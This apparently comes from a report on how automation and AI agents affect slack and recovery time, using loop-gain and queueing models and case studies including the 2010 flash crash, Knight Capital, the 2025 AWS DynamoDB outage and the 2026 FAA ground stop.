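
Organizations may also overestimate how fast they would respond. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) identifies problems that include AI incidents being detected too late and response capacity that "exists on paper only". An organization that has never practised its plan knows little about its real action time.

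### Errors that go round a loop

Some errors return to the place where they started. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. If the predictions influence what buyers pay, they also influence the data behind the next predictions. Loop gain is the factor by which an error is multiplied each time it passes once round the loop. After *n* rounds,

error = first error × (loop gain)ⁿ.

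In a feedback loop with a gain of 1.2, each round multiplies an error by 1.2, so an error of 1 percent grows to about 6.2 percent after ten rounds. With a gain of 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.1 percent. Two pricing programs form such a loop when each sets its price as a multiple of the other's, and the loop's gain is the product of the two multiples.

A check inside the loop lowers the gain, the factor by which an error is multiplied each round. If a reviewer removes a fifth of the error in every round, a gain of 1.2 falls to 0.96. After ten rounds, the error is about two-thirds of its original size, but without the reviewer it would be more than six times its original size. So a company that removes a mediocre check can make a stable process unstable. The same reviewer would help little if the gain were 3, because the error would still more than double each round.

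The formula measures time in rounds, and agents can complete rounds much faster than people. Ten rounds might take two offices a month by letter but take two agents ten minutes. This speed shortens the recovery window if the gain is above 1, but makes the error die out sooner if the gain is below 1.

Kolt and colleagues argue that when risks spread exponentially, the harm from delaying regulation often multiplies, while the burden of acting early, for instance by requiring extra safeguards, often grows only additively. With a gain of 1.2, waiting four rounds roughly doubles the error. The argument applies only if the gain is above 1, and they accept that researchers still need to examine it in specific settings.

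The model assumes a constant gain, a single error and no outside intervention. In reality, growth eventually reaches a limit, such as an empty account, and the gain can change. Williams and Yampolskiy describe early adaptive controllers, which adjusted their own settings as they ran a machine. Such a controller could work smoothly for a long time and then suddenly oscillate. Its settings had drifted during the calm period because it had received too little varied information to estimate them. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller settled again. Designers could not predict this before the controller ran the real machine, and operators who had never seen it could not understand it. A loop that is stable in tests may not stay stable if its parts continue to learn.

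### Waiting for a reviewer

Faster work also creates more work for the people who have to find and correct its errors. Bianchi and colleagues note that if a person and a model make errors at the same rate per task, the faster one makes more errors in the same time. At a 1 percent error rate, a person who completes 50 tasks a day makes one error every two days, while an agent that completes 1,000 makes ten a day.

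Queueing theory shows how quickly this can use up slack. Imagine one reviewer and a queue of items. Utilization, *u*, is the fraction of the time that the reviewer is busy. The average wait before the reviewer starts on an item is

*u* / (1 − *u*) service times,

where a service time is the average time needed to review one item. The wait is one service time at 50 percent utilization, 4 at 80 percent, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent.

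Suppose a review takes six minutes on average, so the reviewer can handle ten items an hour. If eight items arrive each hour, items wait 24 minutes on average. If agents raise the arrival rate by about a fifth, to nine and a half an hour, the average wait nearly quintuples to 114 minutes. If more than ten arrive each hour, the queue grows for as long as that rate continues.

The formula assumes that items arrive independently and at random at a constant average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that the reviewer takes items in order. It also assumes that no item leaves the queue before review and that the load lasts long enough for the average wait to settle. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still rise steeply near full capacity. Bursts of arrivals would make the waits longer, which is a serious complication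 for agents because several may react to the same event at once.

When the reviewer has only 5 percent of the day free, an urgent fault that joins this queue will wait almost two hours on average for a decision, which is far too long for a ten-minute recovery window. A manager who looks only at the workload might miss this delay and think there was still some room. In *When AI agents misbehave*, the safety researcher Woods (2025) lists adapting before a system approaches saturation as one of five developments that could help networks of people and software agents coordinate. On these figures, adaptation would have to begin before the reviewer is visibly overloaded.

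### How agents could add slack

An agent could also improve every quantity in these models, most obviously detection. It can read every log entry at any hour, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) contrasts older tools, which often apply fixed rules to a narrow task, with agents that adjust to unfamiliar situations and need little supervision. If such agents work as intended, they shorten detection time for the combinations of faults that Perrow worried about most, which designers have not imagined and so cannot write rules for. Maas also suggests researching whether AI could recognize "signatures of failure", although he ends his article by warning that "the error always gets through".

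Agents could also shorten decision time by explaining what has gone wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a simulated household robot that explained its failures in ordinary language. The explanations were about 90 percent accurate and helped inexperienced users choose the right correction. They were most useful when they included context, such as an object being too far away for the robot's arm. But a convincing wrong explanation can delay a decision more than having no explanation. Williams and Yampolskiy compare it with two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island that disagreed and added to the confusion.

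Adding an agent to work in parallel with the overloaded reviewer shortens the queue. If the agent reviews as quickly and as well as the reviewer, and nine and a half items still arrive each hour, each is busy less than half the time and the average wait falls from 114 minutes to under two. Few companies could hire a second expert for just the busiest hour of the week, but they may be able to start another copy of an agent at short notice.

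The same flexibility lets a general-purpose agent substitute in a job that nobody prepared it for, even in tightly coupled systems, where Perrow thought improvised substitutes were rare. But if the substitute shares a model or provider with the agent it replaces, it may fail for the same reason. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a backup that does not use AI for systems that operators cannot easily correct or take offline. They warn that a human backup who has stopped practising the task will struggle to take it over suddenly.

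Agents that act in software may also allow more time for recovery, because engineers can often restore an earlier version of a program or database, whereas they cannot reverse the melting of a reactor core. If the company keeps good backups, a fault that would otherwise become permanent after ten minutes may stay correctable for days. This applies only while the effects remain inside the software. Nobody can reliably take back leaked data or a message that a customer has read, and an agent that controls a pump or a power line acts on the physical world. For language models connected to a car's controls, Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation. The screen adds a buffer before irreversible actions but makes the system somewhat slower.

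Better agents and well-placed checks would reduce loop gain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "cascading reliability failures", in which one agent passes on an error and the next accepts it as valid. Making individual agents more reliable reduces the number of these errors, though agents that share a model are less able to correct one another. *Looking Forward* (2025) recommends checkpoints that stop untrustworthy outputs from moving between the layers of an AI system, especially before high-stakes or irreversible decisions. Agents could run many of these checks themselves. Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks, because people cannot check enough by hand.

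Organizations may also have time to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. In this view, people and organizations would keep most of the control, and controlling AI would make up a growing share of people's work. Gradual adoption would let organizations learn which human steps had been useful as buffers before removing them everywhere. But one company or market could still change quickly even if average adoption is slow, and a single badly designed connection there can be enough to cause an accident.

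### Why theory can't give the net effect

People who say agents add slack and people who say they remove it are often describing the same agent. In the example with the ten-minute window, the agent cut the total response time from 27 minutes to 3 but also shortened the window from 30 minutes to 10. The company's spare time therefore rose from three minutes to seven. Had the window shrunk to two minutes, the response would have come a minute too late. We can't tell from Perrow's theory or from the case for agents which outcome is typical.

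The result also depends on how managers use the capacity that agents free up. With the second reviewer, the average wait was under two minutes. If managers then doubled the number of items to 19 an hour, both reviewers would be busy 95 percent of the time and the average wait would rise to about 56 minutes. That is still shorter than the original 114 minutes, and the company would complete twice as much work, but most of the new slack would be gone. Maas's point about competing objectives is most convincing here, because a company can show the extra output it gets from using spare capacity but has to explain the cost of leaving it idle.

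Improving one quantity may also affect another. For example, faster detection produces more alerts, which lengthens the queue if people have to review them. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that, in teams of people and AI, the risks are so interconnected that isolated technical fixes often leave the underlying causes in place. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that focusing too much on models' capabilities leads people to underestimate both what agents can do and the risks they create. Testing one agent on its own cannot show how quickly its reviewers respond or which other agents use the same database.

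Evidence about agents' net effect on slack has to come from whole systems, preferably studied both before and after they adopt agents. System accidents are too rare for a simple count to be informative within a few years. Companies could learn sooner by tracking how long they take to detect and reverse ordinary faults, how busy their reviewers are, and how many errors get past each check.

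## Failures in automated markets

Exchanges and online shops record prices as they change, so investigators can often reconstruct a market failure round by round or second by second. One of the simplest cases involved two booksellers and an out-of-print book about flies.

### A book for $23.7 million

In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 developmental biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. Two shops offered new copies, profnath at $1,730,045.91 and bordeebook at $2,198,177.95. Eisen checked the prices every day, worked out the sellers' pricing rules and described them in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

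Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

With this loop gain, the prices grew by almost 27 percent a day. Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which allows ten rounds:

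$2,198,177.95 × 1.2684¹⁰ ≈ $23.7 million.

If the gain is not rounded, the answer comes within $50 of the highest price Eisen recorded, $23,698,655.93.

Each pricing rule made sense by itself. Profnath undercut its only rival by a fraction of a percent, as a seller with a copy in stock might well do. Bordeebook probably had no copy. Druett (2011) recounts Eisen's explanation that it planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so its price had to cover that cost. If profnath's price had stayed at $40, bordeebook would have set its own at about $51 and left it there. Prices kept rising because each rule responded to the other. When one seller undercuts by 0.17 percent, any mark-up above about 0.17 percent by the other gives a gain above 1, and a reseller needs a larger mark-up than that to stay in business.

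The spiral was also slow. If it began at $35.54 and grew at the same daily rate, it took about 46 days to reach the $2.2 million that Eisen first saw, which gave the sellers time to notice. A price ceiling of $1,000 in either program would have stopped the climb after about two weeks.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price spiral ended when profnath noticed it and cut its price. The cut removed the accumulated error but not the feedback gain, so prices would have started climbing again unless someone also changed a rule or added a ceiling.

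### High prices without a runaway

Pricing programs can also harm customers when prices don't spiral. Suppose two shops sell the same heater, and each program sets its price at $20 plus 60 percent of the rival's price. If both start at $30, they move to $38, then $42.80, then $45.68, and eventually settle at $50. An accidental change to one price soon dies out, because it shrinks to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of its size each time it passes through both programs. If the shops could have made a reasonable profit at $30, customers pay $20 too much per heater for as long as the rules stay in place.

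Pricing programs that learn by trial and error might come to charge more than the competitive price without anyone writing a rule that aims for it. Economists call this possibility algorithmic collusion. It is a competition problem rather than an accident of the kind Perrow described, because no fault spreads and there is no limited time in which to recover. A circuit breaker that halts trading when prices move too far would not trip, because the prices stay steady. A market could easily have either high prices or instability without the other, so evidence that algorithms charge too much is not evidence that they make markets unstable.

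### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and securities. According to its executive summary, reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the market was short of buyers before anything unusual happened.

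Much of the trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were worried about government debt in Europe, and by 2:30 p.m. the waiting orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. It used a program set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using traders as well as programs that accounted for price and time.

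The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster because it set its selling rate by volume.

A simple model shows when such a rule can make selling trigger increasing amounts of further selling. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in the next minute, as buyers resell to one another. The program then sells 0.09*k* more, so the loop gain is 0.09*k*, which exceeds 1 if *k* is above about 11. The official account gives no value for *k*, and much of that afternoon's trading had other causes. But contracts were changing hands fast. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while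 adding only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this "hot-potato" trading. Gensler (2010), then chairman of the CFTC, compared it in *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* to a tennis rally, which can go on for a long time before anyone wins the point.

High volume normally suggests plenty of buyers, but here traders were passing the same contracts among themselves. The program relied on volume as an indirect measure of demand, much as the operators at Three Mile Island relied on the pressurizer level. By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-Mini had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

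At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard activates when waiting orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, as it does each morning. Buyers came back, and the E-Mini's price steadied and began to recover.

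The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of the total after prices had started to rise. The size of the sale alone can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

### Pauses that helped and pauses that hurt

A separate crisis hit individual shares at about 2:45. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. The checks took time because staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, how much they had already lost and whether exchanges might later cancel their trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms left the market altogether, while others went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

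Customers' orders to sell kept arriving, including orders placed in advance to sell if a share fell below a certain price. Nobody was left to buy at a sensible price, so some of these orders were matched with "stub quotes", which are placeholder offers that firms post far from the market price only to satisfy a rule requiring them to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. But over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

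The exchange's pause and the firms' pauses had opposite effects. The exchange's pause in E-Mini trading stopped buyers and sellers together, and new orders could build up before the next trade. A firm that paused its own trading protected itself but withdrew its buy orders while sellers carried on. Each firm's safeguard was reasonable on its own, but together they removed the buy orders that could have absorbed the selling.

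After the flash crash of May 6, 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' 2:40 p.m. prices. Cancelling a trade works only if the exchange acts before the parties make other decisions that depend on it.

### Disputes about the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out the traders who bought and sold all day without holding much, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, about 5% of what the fund company wanted to sell. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Together, the two groups could absorb only a small part of such a sale.

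The 16 fast accounts also behaved normally. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. The relationship for high-frequency traders was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, but it changed for the slower market makers. They found no sign of a fast-trading program malfunctioning, but the market could not absorb the programs' usual trading. The data cover only completed trades, however, so they can't show which traders withdrew orders before anyone could accept them.

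In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. This matches the official account, but the two are not fully independent, because regulators based their account partly on an early version of the same research.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, emphasize a breakdown in the links between markets. Arbitrageurs buy something where it is cheap and sell it, or something equivalent, where it is more expensive, which normally connects a large seller to buyers in other markets. If they stop, the seller reaches only the buyers in one market (Menkveld 2017). INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices on different exchanges diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the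 first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, which seems right, because diverging prices may be an early symptom of the shortage of buyers rather than its cause.

The finding suggests that coupling between markets can help absorb a shock as well as spread it. Arbitrage carried the fall from the E-Mini into shares, because arbitrageurs who bought futures sold shares at the same time. It also let buyers of shares absorb some of the selling pressure on the futures. Whether such a link does more good than harm depends on how much spare capacity the other market has.

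Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the April 2015 arrest of Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in Britain. The CFTC accused him of placing large sell orders that he never meant to complete and claimed that this contributed directly to the crash. The claim is disputed, and the data are consistent with the official explanation from 2010, which explained the crash without him.

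These accounts are largely compatible. A big sale, thin buying, fast resale and failing arbitrage could each have made the others worse. It is still unclear how far prices would have fallen if any one of them had been absent.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in the system that sent its orders to exchanges. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

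The error had a long history. Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to the market. An old function called Power Peg had done the same, with a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

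In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and no one checked it.

The first signs were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to staff from about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened. They referred to the order system and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders reached the eighth server. Power Peg started up without its counter and kept sending orders to the market for each customer order it received, long after that order had been filled.

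Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had also mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of shares. Another part of its software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the system that was sending orders.

Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the total passed it. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

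Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a software fault, but here it reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, so more customer orders set off the same fault. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting it would have stopped the losses from growing, even if no one understood the cause.

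Power Peg kept sending orders because it lacked the feedback that should have stopped it. Its earlier orders did not cause it to send more, so no loop amplified the original error. The unwanted orders became so numerous because the system was fast. A clerk who had lost count in the same way might have placed a few dozen before someone asked about them.

Knight had also had a more general warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to produce live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC argues that a simple second check of the new code could have prevented the 2012 loss. That is true, but Knight could have added many other checks, and it became clear only after the 2012 failure that this was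 the one it needed.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money. A customer who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls by 10 percent. The exchange's software automatically closes the position before the price falls that far, to keep the loss from exceeding what the customer put up. This is called liquidation. It involves selling the bitcoin, which can push the price down further and force the software to close other customers' positions.

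On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. By the next day, exchanges had closed positions reportedly worth about $19 billion. That figure measures the size of the positions, not the money their owners lost, and it is uncertain because some exchanges publish only part of their liquidations.

A hypothetical example shows why a fall like this can suddenly get worse. Suppose each 1 percent fall in price forces exchanges to sell $50 million of bitcoin, and it takes $100 million of sales to move the price by 1 percent. The loop gain is 50/100 = 0.5, so an initial fall of 4 percent leads to further falls of 2 percent, 1 percent and so on, totalling about 8 percent. Now suppose buyers become nervous and withdraw enough orders that $40 million of sales moves the price by 1 percent. The gain becomes 50/40 = 1.25, and each round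 of selling is larger than the last. The liquidation rules are the same in both cases, and the gain rises only because there are fewer buy orders, as there were in the E-Mini.

If a liquidation does not raise enough money, many exchanges draw on a reserve fund, and if that isn't enough, they close some profitable positions belonging to other customers. Several exchanges used this last resort, called auto-deleveraging, in October 2025. It protects the exchange, but it can harm a customer who holds two positions that offset each other. If the exchange closes the profitable one, the customer is left with the losing one and nothing to offset it.

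### Applying the three criteria

The four cases come out differently on the three criteria introduced earlier.

| Case | Anticipated? | Visible at the time? | Time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book prices, 2011 | Apparently not | Both prices were public, but each seller's rule was private | Days or weeks |
| Flash crash, 2010 | In part, since the exchange had a safeguard against cascades | Prices and volume were visible, but volume was misleading | A few minutes, and only seconds at the end |
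| Knight Capital, 2012 | No, though a second check might have caught the missed server | Staff saw the positions but not their source | About 90 minutes before the market opened, then 45 minutes of growing losses |
| Crypto liquidations, 2025 | Yes, exchanges had rules for it | Only in part, since customers could not see all the positions at risk | Very little for most customers |

The flash crash is the strongest candidate for a system accident. The Chicago exchange had anticipated that falling prices could set off more selling, but the official account describes a less familiar combination, in which a program set its selling pace by trading volume while fast traders inflated that volume by trading with one another. People had little chance of understanding this within four minutes. One difficulty with calling the crash a system accident is that Perrow's definition requires several failures,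 and most of the programs worked as their owners intended. The same difficulty applies to the book prices, which were also so loosely coupled that the sellers could have corrected them at any time.

The Knight Capital failure fits the definition better than its reputation as a simple blunder suggests. The old code, the missing counter, the reused setting and the missed server were all harmless until they combined. The automatic e-mail that nobody read was also not a warning in the sense used earlier, because no responsible person had described the danger. But tight coupling only partly explains the size of the loss, because Knight could have disconnected its system at any point in those 45 minutes and had no rule requiring staff to do so.

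The crypto liquidations were not a system accident, because exchanges knew the path that the damage would follow and had written rules for it.

Speed and feedback are separate dangers. The booksellers' loop had a gain well above 1, but it took weeks to produce an absurd price, and the mistake cost almost nothing. Knight had no such loop and lost over $10 million for each minute of the fault. In the E-Mini, feedback and speed occurred together, and only an automatic pause was quick enough to matter. Regulators and exchanges have since added other trading halts. A firm assessing its own exposure therefore has to measure both the gain of its loops and the time it takes to disconnect.

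None of these failures is known to have depended on a language-model agent. The first three happened about a decade before companies began to sell such agents. Some traders may have used them in October 2025, but the exchanges' fixed liquidation rules can produce a cascade without them. Neither bookseller's program could detect that $2 million was an absurd price for an out-of-print book on flies. An agent with a general knowledge of books might have refused to ask that much, or it might equally have trusted the other seller's price as evidence of the book's value.

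## Failures in automated infrastructure without AI agents

Cloud services, air traffic control and power grids depend heavily on automation that follows fixed rules. Three failures in such systems between 2024 and 2026 had no known AI agent involvement, so they give a baseline for judging failures that do involve an agent. If ordinary software can start a fault in seconds and leave people puzzled for an hour, an agent's involvement in a similar failure is weak evidence that agents add to the risk.

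### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service it runs from data centers in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains in detail how the failure happened, but because it is the company's own account, it is less reliable on whether AWS should have prevented the failure. The times below are Pacific.

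A program reaches DynamoDB by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) converts that name into the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. These machines change constantly as AWS adds capacity or hardware breaks, so AWS uses software to update the DNS records. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a plan that listed the machines for each name. Three others, called Enactors, applied the plans. Each ran independently in a separate group of data centers so that updates would continue if one Enactor stopped.

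The failure took five steps.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, name by name. It then met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor picked up one of these and applied it quickly to every name.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
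4. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had made its check only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the active one. This removed every address for the region's main name and left the records in a state that no Enactor could update.

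Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. AWS had foreseen that Enactors might conflict. They made each change as a single transaction, so a name could not end up with parts of two plans, and the age check was meant to keep out old plans. But the old plan was complete and consistent, and it had still been new when the Enactor checked it. Repeating the check immediately before each change would probably have kept it out.

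The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to. At 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after the failure began, they identified DNS as the source. The outage had also disrupted tools they needed to finish the repair. By 1:15 they had a workaround that restored those tools and reconnected some internal services. They restored the addresses at 2:25, after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

### Why the outage outlasted its cause

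AWS dates the end of the whole event to 2:20 p.m., about 14.5 hours after it began. The missing addresses account for less than a fifth of that time. The rest was a cascade, in which the failure of one part helped cause the failure of the next.

| Part of AWS | Start of trouble | End of trouble | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database addresses | 11:48 p.m. | 2:25 a.m. | Restored the records by hand |
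| Server leases | 11:48 p.m. | 5:28 a.m. | Limited incoming work and restarted the lease managers |
| Network settings for new servers | 6:21 a.m. | 10:36 a.m. | Reduced the load |
| Load balancers | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. | Switched off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. and restored it at 2:09 p.m. |

EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual servers, failed next. A management program holds a "lease" on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes by checking the machine's state. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases slowly ran out. AWS cannot start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease.

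When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew a very large number of leases at once. The work took so long that attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. AWS describes the result as congestive collapse, a state in which a system is so overloaded with retries and queued work that it completes almost nothing.

An example with invented figures shows how a system can get stuck like this. Suppose a manager can set up 100 leases a minute and handles requests in order, without discarding expired ones. Each request expires after ten minutes, and the machine then sends a new one. If 500 machines need leases at once, the last waits five minutes and all of them succeed. If 3,000 need them at once, the first 1,000 succeed and the other 2,000 requests expire. The manager then spends 20 minutes processing those expired requests. By the time it reaches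 the replacements, they have expired too, and it stays busy without ever granting another lease.

With these figures, the manager eventually recovers on its own only if fewer than 2,000 machines lose their leases together. If more do, someone has to empty the queue and let the machines back in gradually. In batches of 500, the remaining 2,000 would all have leases in 20 minutes.

AWS's engineers eventually did something similar, but they had no established procedure for this situation and took care not to make it worse. They tried several other measures first. At 4:14 a.m., nearly two hours after the addresses came back, they restricted incoming work and began restarting managers, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back 74 minutes later.

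Repairing the addresses early enough could therefore have prevented the lease collapse. Leases expired gradually between 11:48 p.m. and 2:24 a.m., so an earlier repair would have left fewer to renew. AWS does not estimate when the number became too large, and nobody watching at the time would have known that such a point existed.

The recovery of the leases caused the next problem. New servers could start again, but the system that distributes the network settings they needed to communicate had a backlog. Load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, use automatic health checks to remove any machine that doesn't respond. The checks now covered new servers whose settings had not arrived, so healthy equipment failed one check and passed another, and the software repeatedly removed it and put it back. This extra work overloaded the checking system, which delayed the checks and led the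 software to take whole groups of machines out of use. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off the automatic removal.

Redshift, a database product, took even longer to recover. Its automation replaces machines whose security credentials have expired, and it kept requesting replacements while EC2 could not supply them. AWS finished restoring service to the affected customers at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the first fault.

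### Where looser coupling held

Servers already running before the failure stayed healthy throughout. A machine needs a lease before AWS can start a virtual server on it or change the state of an existing one, but existing servers can keep running without one. Customers could therefore wait out the failure unless they needed more servers that morning.

Customers who had copies of their database tables in other regions could also keep using those copies. The copies fell behind the tables in Virginia but caught up by 2:32 a.m. They provided slack in the sense used earlier, and customers had to set them up beforehand.

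Distance from Northern Virginia did not fully protect customers. Some Redshift customers around the world could not run queries with their usual credentials, because Redshift used a service there to look up users' groups. AWS calls this a defect. In Perrow's terms, it was a common-mode connection, and customers in other regions had little reason to suspect it.

### The air traffic ground stop of November 2026

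On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that the stop lasted from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, though some officials have said it lasted about four hours. It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001.

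The FAA traced the trouble to its telecommunications network, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing old copper lines with optical fiber. Investigators looked at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician had been installing a new router, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The network was receiving only about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, but that was enough to overwhelm older equipment and make radio and radar data unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic.

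Officials and the contractor have since given three explanations. On 30 November, L3Harris announced that it had found an incompatibility between two types of router. The company said this incompatibility, made worse by a recent change from copper to fiber, had set off a flood of messages.

FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress an account with a different emphasis the next day. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, he testified that the technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. The technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fiber line was preventing the router from configuring itself properly. The technician eventually forced the installation through, which flooded a backup copper line with signals that spread across the network.

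Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate on 2 December that L3Harris had configured and placed the router in a way that made messages circulate repeatedly. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he called this the vendor's error and said the router itself was sound.

The FAA had not confirmed the contractor's finding by early December. Bedford's account came from a preliminary analysis that officials were still evaluating. The explanations are partly compatible, since a faulty line could leave a router badly configured, and a router of another make could then respond to its messages by sending more. They differ mainly on who should have prevented the failure, and everyone who offered an explanation had an interest in the answer.

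Those involved disputed some basic facts. L3Harris said it had asked a router manufacturer to modify its software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new routers, said it had received no such request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). Cisco, which made the older routers, had not commented. Duffy complained that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs, while the company said FAA officials had been reading them since 14 November. Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

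Senators wanted to know why this installation had failed when 68 earlier ones had caused no trouble. That record is too short to rule out an occasional failure. If one installation in 50 caused such a failure, independently of the others, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of completing 68 without one. L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, so a fault too rare to appear in the first 68 could appear many times in the full program.

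The FAA had also begun using an AI-based tool called SMART three days before the ground stop, which led some people to suspect it. SMART analyzes weather, schedules and traffic and recommends adjustments to staff, who make the decisions. Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* reports denials from both the FAA and the tool's maker. Bedford said the agency saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related", as quoted in The Tribune's *"Don't believe so": US Transportation Secy rules out cyberattack in FAA outage*. He spoke a day after the failure, before anyone had established the cause, but the later evidence supports him. L3Harris also blamed routers, although it had good reason to prefer a different explanation.

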